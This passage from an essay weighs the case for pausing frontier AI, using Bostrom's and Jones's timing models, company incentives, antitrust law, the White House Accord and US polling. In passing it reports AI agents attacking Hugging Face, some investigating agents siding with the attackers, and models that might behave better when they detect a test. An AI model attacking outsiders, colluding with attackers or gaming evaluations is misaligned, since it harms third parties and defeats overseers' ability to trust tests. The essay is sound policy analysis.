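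Dickens also expects AI to speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because AI is best at tasks with easily measured results. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's agents had a clear score to aim for when they did so well on supervision, which fits his view. Safety makes up a larger share of the research that AI carries out at Anthropic, which points the other way, but that share only measures how compute is used, and the safety work may be making less progress with it.

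He admits one important point against his view, which is that the public already dislikes AI, and if it starts taking people's jobs, support for a pause could grow faster than the companies' resistance. He hopes this happens but doesn't want to rely on it. He also concedes that even a pause "as soon as possible" may not come until AI reaches human level, because governments may not be ready to act before then.

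Dickens has the stronger case, mainly because the plan to wait works only if someone recognises the right moment, stops when they have the most to lose by stopping, and can trust the AI that does the safety research. That trust would be misplaced today, because some of the agents investigating the Hugging Face attack sided with the attackers. But an early pause is worth much less if it ends abruptly or leaves nothing in place for the next pause.

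### Evidence that could change people's minds

People disagree partly about values, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for AI's benefits. They also start from very different estimates of the danger. In 2023, Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1% to 2%, and worried more that enforcing a global pause would lead to tyranny. But many disagreements are about facts that people could observe in the next few years.

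| Disagreement | Evidence for slowing down | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Can safety research advance on existing models? | Researchers cure known faults, such as agents attacking outsiders, without needing a stronger model | Work on those faults stalls until a stronger model comes out |
| Do safety methods carry over? | Methods developed on one generation keep working on the next | Each generation needs new methods, so long work on old models is mostly wasted |
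| Does progress catch up after a delay? | The next models are late by about the length of the delay | The next models arrive on the original schedule |
| Do other developers take over? | Rivals slow down too, or stay behind | Customers and researchers move to less careful companies |

The most useful measurement for choosing between an early and a late pause would be how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. A late pause looks better if safety research gains at least as much, but if it keeps gaining less, every month of waiting makes the problem harder.

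When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its researchers quickly moved most of their experiments to other models. A company can therefore cut one project sharply and barely slow down, so the arrival date of its next generation of models is better evidence of a slowdown than the amount of compute it took from a single project.

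## What would be lost by delay?

A slowdown could make AI safer and still be a mistake if too many people die whom AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI would cure those diseases and make everyone richer, each year of delay would mean more deaths and lower incomes. Economists call such losses the opportunity cost of delay, meaning the value of what people give up by choosing it.

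The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a serious subject, now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe, while a patient who refuses surgery still has the disease. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

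A pause at the frontier would leave today's AI in hospitals and offices, so people would keep the benefits they already get from it. The argument against delay depends on future systems doing much more, such as providing the cures that Amodei expects.

### How much safety a year has to buy

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as:

fall in the risk of catastrophe × what a catastrophe would destroy > benefits lost in that year

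The 60 million yearly deaths are roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that safe advanced AI would prevent nearly all of them, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay then costs 0.75% of humanity, while lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 1% of humanity on average. So the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. Going from 10% to 9% is worth a year, but going from 10% to 9.5% isn't. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because AI would have saved the people who died waiting only if it had turned out to be safe. At a 20% risk, it is 0.6 points.)

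If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even point falls to about 0.38 points. It also falls if AI cures diseases without stopping ageing, which makes the case for hurrying much weaker. Many of the people who die in a given year are old, and a cure might give them ten more years, whereas a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. If the comparison counts years of life instead of lives, the break-even point is 0.75 × 10 / 40, or about 0.19 points.

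Delaying AI can do as much harm when adoption is slow as when it is fast. If hospitals and regulators need ten years to turn AI's discoveries into treatments, a one-year delay still moves every treatment back by a year, and just as many people eventually die because of it. The harm is smaller if something other than AI is limiting medical progress. When laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test on patients, a one-year delay in AI may postpone few cures.

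Someone who cares only about her own survival should want to wait a year only if the safety work done in that time lowers the risk from AI by more than her own chance of dying that year. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, that chance is about 0.07%, so a reduction of even a tenth of a percentage point would justify waiting. A patient with a 5% chance of dying would need a reduction of more than 5 points. Bostrom adds that a society that prioritizes the worst off should hurry more, because old, sick or poor people have the least to lose and the most to gain.

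### People who don't exist yet

Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it counts only the interests of existing people. On an impersonal view, extinction is also bad because it prevents future people from ever existing. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, about 16 times today's population would be born in the next thousand years.

A year's delay costs most of these people nothing, because they will be born after AI arrives either way. Extinction would cost them everything. Counting them therefore raises the stakes without adding much to the cost of delay, and the break-even point falls:

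| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Only people now alive count | The whole future is worth 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 0.75 points | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.038 | 0.0038 |
| One in ten | 0.075 | 0.0075 | 0.00075 |

Bostrom was once best known for the case in favor of delay. In 2003 he showed that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He leaves that view for future work in his 2026 paper.

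The break-even point stays above zero because humanity could also die out from something else, such as an engineered pandemic. Suppose the chance of this is 0.05% a year and safe AI would remove it. To break even, a year's delay must then lower the risk from AI by at least 0.05 percentage points, however much the future is worth. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these two kinds of risk against each other and was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also found that people who value only their own survival should accept even larger risks, which is worrying if a few such people get to decide.

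### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would make everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old is now, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

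(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching now would be better than never launching at any risk below about 97%, or below 33% if AI added only 20 years to people's lives. But even where the 97% limit applies, launching now at a 90% risk could be far worse than launching in ten years, when the risk might be much lower.

His next model therefore asks how long to wait. It assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people keep dying at the usual rate. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

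| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety work is very slow, waiting achieves little, so launching at once is usually best. When it is very fast, the risk soon becomes tiny and a short wait is enough. The longest waits are best between these extremes, when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

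Many of these waits are probably too short, because the model has too many people dying in the first few years. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets the rate at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The real rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. In his model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

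(m − n) / (m + k)

Here m is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, n is the rate after it, and k is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, k is about 10.5%. With m at 2.5%, developers should launch after eight months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. With m at 0.75%, they should wait about 11 years, until the risk has fallen to 6%. Because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, the right wait is somewhat less than 11 years, but far more than eight months.

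The simple rule explains why the difference is so large. In the first year, safety work lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. This is barely enough to offset the loss from a year's delay at Bostrom's death rate, but it is more than three times the loss at the real rate. So even if only people now alive count, a delay of several years can be right at levels of risk that many researchers consider plausible, provided that safety work lowers the risk this fast.

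Bostrom also varies his other assumptions. Giving less weight to later years lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, but if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is not to wait. In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once developers have the actual system to study. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk is 20% when the system first becomes available, the best pause is 1.3 years.

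This version is the basis of his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would have developers move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause briefly before releasing it fully. The advice to move quickly depends on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes without measuring. Today's models are already useful for alignment research, so some of the gains he expects at the end may be available now. His plan also requires someone to stop at the most profitable moment, which Dickens considers unlikely.

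### Whose lives, and whose decision?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of the paper that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He said they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. He wrote that in the surgery comparison, Bostrom lets a social planner decide on the operation and leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He wouldn't endorse that view on its own, but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others.

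Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. By the first formula, a 3% chance would have been enough. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the person-affecting view alone, because nobody alive today would exist if an earlier generation had taken that gamble and lost.

Defenders of Bostrom replied that most people do care mainly about the living. They pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were simply asked about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. Critics answered that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. Both sides could be right, because someone can care much more about her parents than about distant descendants and still not want humanity to end. Even modest concern for the future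 lowers the break-even point considerably. It drops by half if all future people together count only as much as those now alive.

Life expectancy also doesn't show how the risk is shared. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can represent the expected fraction of people who die. His first formula would therefore count a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each as an improvement, because 4% of 1,400 is 56 years, but hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. Bostrom's later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life, but most of the waits change only slightly.

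Häggström adds in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper contains "not a word about consent". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to superintelligence, but he doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly answers this, because studying a patient's chances doesn't settle who should decide on the operation. But the surgery comparison makes the decision look more personal than it is, because a patient who chooses surgery risks only his own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's.

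### Why extra income matters less

AI could also make people much richer, and the economist Charles Jones has studied how much danger that would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He calls his risk figures "completely made up", and uses them to find out which assumptions matter. In his model, people should keep using the AI as long as:

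extra growth ≥ yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life

He measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. Americans' choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they each consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. Since 10% is more than the 1% yearly risk times 6, people should start using the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, they shouldn't use it at all, because 2% × 6 is 12%.

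As people get richer, extra income adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so the value of a year of life rises. In this example, they should stop using the AI when that value reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income declines. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years. Their incomes grow 55-fold, and they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a 4% total risk of extinction.

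Economists usually describe this decline with a number called gamma. Equal gains from every doubling correspond to a gamma of 1, and gains that halve each time to a gamma of 2. Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble taken when people adopt the AI. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
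|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a gamma of 2, even unlimited income justifies a risk of only 7.1%. On Jones's scale, a year of life is worth 6 at today's income and 7 with unlimited income. To move from the first to the second, someone would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death, or about 14%. The 7.1% limit is half that because ordinary growth would make people richer without AI.

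Longer lives make a much bigger difference than extra income. In Jones's model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. So unless extra income keeps its value unusually well, only longer lives can justify a large risk of extinction in the model. Bostrom would also accept a large risk for better lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years but made each year twice as good, he would accept a risk of up to 67% to launch it now rather than never. In Jones's model with a gamma of 2, income alone couldn't produce such an improvement, because even unlimited income would make a year of life only a sixth better.

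We can also apply the break-even rule using Jones's values. Suppose AI would double everyone's income but prevent no deaths, and that gamma is 2. Each person then loses 0.5 on Jones's scale from a year's delay, but would lose about 260 in a catastrophe (about 40 years of life, each worth 6.5). So the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.5 / 260, or about 0.2 percentage points. Even if AI made income unlimited, the threshold would be only about 0.36 points.

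In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With unlimited income and a gamma of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The risk rises in the second case because Jones compares using AI with never using it, which would deny longer lives to all later generations. The earlier result that future people are a reason for caution still holds if people are only deciding whether to wait, because later generations would then get those longer lives anyway, and extinction is the main thing that could take them away.

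Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until researchers have lowered the risk, but his model doesn't include this option. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code, he found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Adopting AI while learning its dangers

The models so far assume that people launch AI at a single moment. In practice, they can start using it in some places and hold it back in others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and by then some sectors can't switch back. For example, schools may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm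 learning.

In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology are stuck with it. Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. After t quiet years, the chance that it is dangerous is:

0.2 × e^(−0.05t) / (0.2 × e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

This comes to 13% after ten years and 8% after twenty. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and the others should follow as people become more confident. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, the whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt it.

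If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its benefits in later decades are so large that missing the first few years matters little. Faster growth justifies slower adoption only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

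Companies will tend to adopt AI too fast because they get the profits and bear only part of the damage. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the riskier uses, or letting low-risk sectors adopt AI freely while high-risk ones wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman's exact figures deserve little weight. Their model includes economic output as a benefit but not lives saved, and it can't handle growth of 10% a year, because benefits growing that fast would add up to infinity. It also assumes that people learn about the dangers equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Some dangers of AI became known only because people ran it, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning from use could justify early experiments in a few sectors.

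The model also supports slowing adoption better than it supports slowing research. A power company can keep AI out of its control room while researchers continue to improve the technology. The argument extends to research only if a new AI system is dangerous before customers use it, for instance because the developer runs it on its own computers.

### Keeping the choice open

If people wait, they can still launch superintelligence later, but they can't undo extinction. This makes waiting more valuable when they expect to learn something. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a year of testing would catch some of the dangerous systems in time to fix them. If only people now alive count, the year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points, so the tests would need to catch about 7.5% of the dangerous systems.

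Bostrom's last model includes such tests. Developers start with seven possible values for the risk of catastrophe, ranging from 1% to 99%, all equally likely and averaging 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Leaving aside any safety improvements, one passed test lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failed test raises it to about 80%.

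It is then better for developers to adjust the launch date to test results, launching sooner after good ones and later after bad ones, than to fix it in advance. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers no longer hold back systems that keep passing. The tests are of little use if nobody acts on a failure, or if a model behaves better because it detects the test.

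A delay closes off some choices too. People who die while waiting can't benefit from a later launch, so waiting for information is worth less once the tests stop revealing much. A temporary pause can also become permanent. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering, but Germany's three-month suspension of older nuclear plants in 2011 turned into a complete phase-out. Bostrom fears that an AI pause could become permanent too. On his assumptions, people alive today would lose far more from that than from a delay of a few years.

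## Can companies be left to set their own pace?

One reason to let companies set the pace of development is that a government that imposes a pause may never lift it. Company heads disagree about whether companies can handle this alone. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, he and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued opposite sides at the same conference in San Francisco. Huang said the industry needs no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He thinks a company that finds a fault in its product should stop and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

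Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took Huang's side the same day. In a post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) gave two reasons why companies will be careful without an agreement. Customers don't want agents that ignore their instructions, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind, and companies "face significant liability if their models cause harm". He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and had not first asked anyone else to do the same.

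Altman responds most directly to the competition argument. He wants AI progress to be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) take time and money. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, also reports that Hassabis wants a standards body like the one American stockbrokers fund to police themselves. Musk suggests giving competitors a week or two to test each other's new models. Competitors would look hard for faults, but would also have a reason to exaggerate them.

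Despite their public quarrel, Zuckerberg and Amodei both want outside evaluators, and both think a company should delay a model that isn't safe. But Amodei doubts that companies will keep doing this under pressure. In January he wrote that competition would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks" (the risks from models that act against people's wishes) and that the only solution was legislation.

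### What a disaster would cost the company

Economists call harm to people outside a business deal an external cost. A factory that pollutes a river doesn't pay for the dead fish unless someone forces it to, so it pollutes too much. An AI company is in a similar position if a disaster would harm everyone else more than it would harm the company.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend three more months on safety work, which would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Its owners gain from waiting if:

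fall in risk × what the owners would lose > profit they give up by waiting

The owners can't lose more than the $1 trillion the company is worth, so waiting saves them $1 billion on average, while it saves the world $10 billion. If waiting would also cost them $3 billion in profit because customers would move to rivals, the owners do better by releasing the model now. If the rivals waited too, customers would have nowhere better to go, and waiting might cost the owners only $500 million, so they would prefer to wait.

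This is a good argument for coordination, and it holds even if no one is reckless or greedy. But coordination removes only the cost of losing customers to rivals. If a joint delay cost each company $2 billion, they would all agree to release immediately, even if the world would be better off waiting. So an agreement among companies will tend to produce less delay than the public would want, unless a law or the threat of damages makes up the difference.

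Zuckerberg's argument works better for smaller disasters. OpenAI is reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is more than the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears from rogue agents. The owners of such a company have plenty to lose if courts would make it pay for the damage. It's doubtful that courts would if criminals used the model, or if victims can't prove whose agents attacked them. A company that expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage it causes has only a fifth of the incentive to prevent it. It also couldn't pay victims its full market value, because its shares would collapse along with its business.

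If AI killed everyone, there would be no victims left to sue and no courts to hear the case. The executives would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to avoid it, but each would be weighing only their own life against a possible fortune.

### Reputation, insurance and the courts

Customers can punish only the faults they notice and care about. They will quickly stop using an agent that books the wrong flight. But the Hugging Face attack hurt a company that had nothing to do with the task, and a customer may not mind an agent that gets good results by harming someone else. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, and its revenue still grew by almost 50% that quarter. Revenue might have grown faster without the attack, but such growth is not what one would expect if customers severely punished unsafe companies.

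Meta's delay of Muse is better evidence for Zuckerberg's view, as is Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September *New York Times* report that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems, and that executives dismissed those concerns. Muse is also a consumer product. A company can delay a product for months and still use the model behind it in its own research, where a dangerous model could do harm before any customer sees it.

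Insurance could put a price on some of the risk. An insurer that charges careless companies more gives them a reason to improve before anything goes wrong. American nuclear power has a system like this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plants' operators founded an institute that inspects every plant, and its ratings affect what they pay for insurance. If any reactor has a major accident, the operators of all the others must help pay, so they have reason to care about each other's safety. But the law caps their combined bill at roughly $16 billion, and the system also relies on a government agency that can shut plants down. AI insurers would also have no past catastrophes to base premiums on, and no insurer can cover a $10 trillion loss.

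Another option is to change what courts can award. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a small AI accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the company should pay extra damages for the risk it took. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion disaster, the extra payment would be $10 billion. Companies would then pay for the risk of a disaster while they still have the money. But a jury would have to estimate that risk, and an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would reduce the payment to $100 million. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, which would usually keep the payment below $100 million in this example.

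People who want companies to set their own pace can fairly answer that regulators also make harmful mistakes. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe, the US Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Others attribute part of the drop to different causes, but his explanation of why regulators are too cautious is hard to dismiss. The public blames them for approving a drug that kills people, but rarely notices the deaths caused by approving a good drug late.

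Companies tend to move too fast, and regulators tend to be too cautious. Excessive caution is the worse mistake if AI is about to save many lives and its accidents will be small enough for courts to handle. Haste is worse if an accident could kill millions, because nobody can repair that afterwards. It is therefore reasonable to let companies decide when to release a shopping agent, but not when to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

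### Who profits from a slowdown?

Critics say calls for a slowdown serve the companies that make them. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, accuses Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Amodei has called for the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and has told senators that open-source models are "going down a very dangerous path". The writer compares this to a drug company designing an approval process too costly for generic drug makers to enter the market.

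Rules can have this effect. If every developer had to buy a $20 million audit each year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its sales on it at the present rate, while a start-up with sales of $50 million would spend 40%. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes an August post in which Amodei replied to such criticism, writing that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Whether a rule does so depends on its details. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would spare the start-up, while a licence for every developer would apply to it too.

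The position of every company in the dispute suits its business:

| Company | What its head or the company wants | How this could help its business |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coordinated slowdown | It would be easier to keep its lead, and safety is part of its brand |
| OpenAI | A coordinated slowdown | It is losing money, and a slower race could cost less |
| Meta | Each company decides for itself | It trails the leaders and wants to catch up |
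| Nvidia | No new laws | It sells the chips that companies race with |
| Cohere, a smaller developer | No joint standards set by the leading labs | It might have to follow rules that its rivals wrote |

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports Cohere's objection. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomes "deliberate pacing" but similarly worries that a handful of companies will control it. Since everyone has something to gain, we can't judge from their motives who is right about the danger, but those motives are a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules.

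Evidence about what the companies do would be more useful than guesses about their motives. The charge of self-interest would look much stronger if Anthropic lobbied for rules that small developers can't afford, or asked for exemptions for itself. Internal messages showing that its executives don't believe their own warnings would be even stronger evidence. The charge would look weaker if Anthropic held back a profitable model that failed a safety test while a competitor released a similar one.

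Some people suspect that these warnings are advertising rather than an attempt at capture, since saying a product could take over the world also makes it sound impressive. Warnings that require no sacrifice from the company fit this theory well. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence either way, because companies list every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee is a better sign of sincerity, since they may find something embarrassing. The strength of that evidence depends on what the evaluators can publish, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment.

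Advertising also can't explain why people without AI companies to promote, such as Bengio and Russell, have been asking for limits since 2023.

### Why competitors can't simply agree

Companies may break the law by agreeing to slow down, even if their motives are sincere. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival carmakers agreed to release new engines less often, their customers would get worse cars for the same money. An agreement between AI companies to improve their models more slowly has much the same form.

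Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made this argument in a lawsuit on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of making an illegal deal that reduces the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object to the "shortcut" of a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to several companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

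Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and within days he said the company was collaborating with Anthropic and Google (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*).

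Those remarks may not amount to an agreement, since nobody named a speed or a date. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to prove they lost anything, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models by the end of November. The companies may still have heeded their own calls to slow down, since the models might otherwise have come out sooner, but no outsider could point to a slowdown.

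Good intentions might not protect companies from antitrust law if they agreed to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers had argued that low bids lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors can't defend such a rule by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Judges have good reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to slow a technology can easily make people less safe if the companies choose what to slow. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of having conspired for years to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled.

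Uncertainty about antitrust law does damage even if no company ever loses in court. Plaintiffs who win American antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer may tell a company to avoid even harmless conversations about safety. A legal analyst writing for Lawfare argues that this already discourages cooperation between frontier labs, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Congress could resolve the uncertainty by allowing companies to share test results and agree on safety standards while still forbidding them to discuss prices. But Republican senator Josh Hawley has said that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

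### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump got six companies to sign a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because Trump has adopted "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

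1. The company monitors each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including biological, chemical and hacking risks, and tries to prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

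These layers could catch failures like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI missed several warning signs. An engineer whose managers ignored a warning could turn to an auditor or a board committee. But the committee is part of the same company, and its members owe their loyalty to shareholders, who would bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

The Accord doesn't limit the pace of development. It doesn't set a speed or a level of ability at which a company must stop, so it could slow a company only if fixing a problem takes time and the company chooses to wait. It also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports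 that the companies had already adopted several of the measures.

The text reflects Huang and Zuckerberg's position in the dispute between the company heads. Its signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. This is a small step toward coordination, but it may give antitrust plaintiffs more evidence. A president's encouragement doesn't exempt companies from competition law, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies in 1940.

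### What Americans think of the pace

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, just before the Accord. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% called the pace of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, too small to put the majority in doubt. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast".

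People can think AI is developing too fast without supporting a pause. Someone may want slower progress but distrust any government that would enforce it, and 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well. The Future of Life Institute's poll a year earlier also had a 64% result, but its question was about superintelligence and named a condition for going ahead. The two results are compatible but measure different opinions.

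About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Most Americans therefore want the government to take responsibility for controlling AI, which is hard to reconcile with leaving it to the companies.

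It is less clear how much respondents would give up for slower progress, because the poll didn't ask them to choose between that and cheaper goods or better medicine. In the November elections, some voters backed moratoriums on data centres, which do require giving something up. But people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills and have no opinion about how fast companies should train new models.

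## Which limits on developers have been proposed, and how much time would each gain?

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, so the moratorium might take years to slow their research noticeably. Other proposals would restrict the research directly.

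The length of a limit is a poor guide to the time it gains. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. By that standard, postponing a training run by weeks may gain almost no time if the company's researchers keep making progress in the meantime.

### A ban and a pause

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban building or deploying any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems that take at least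 10^25 operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

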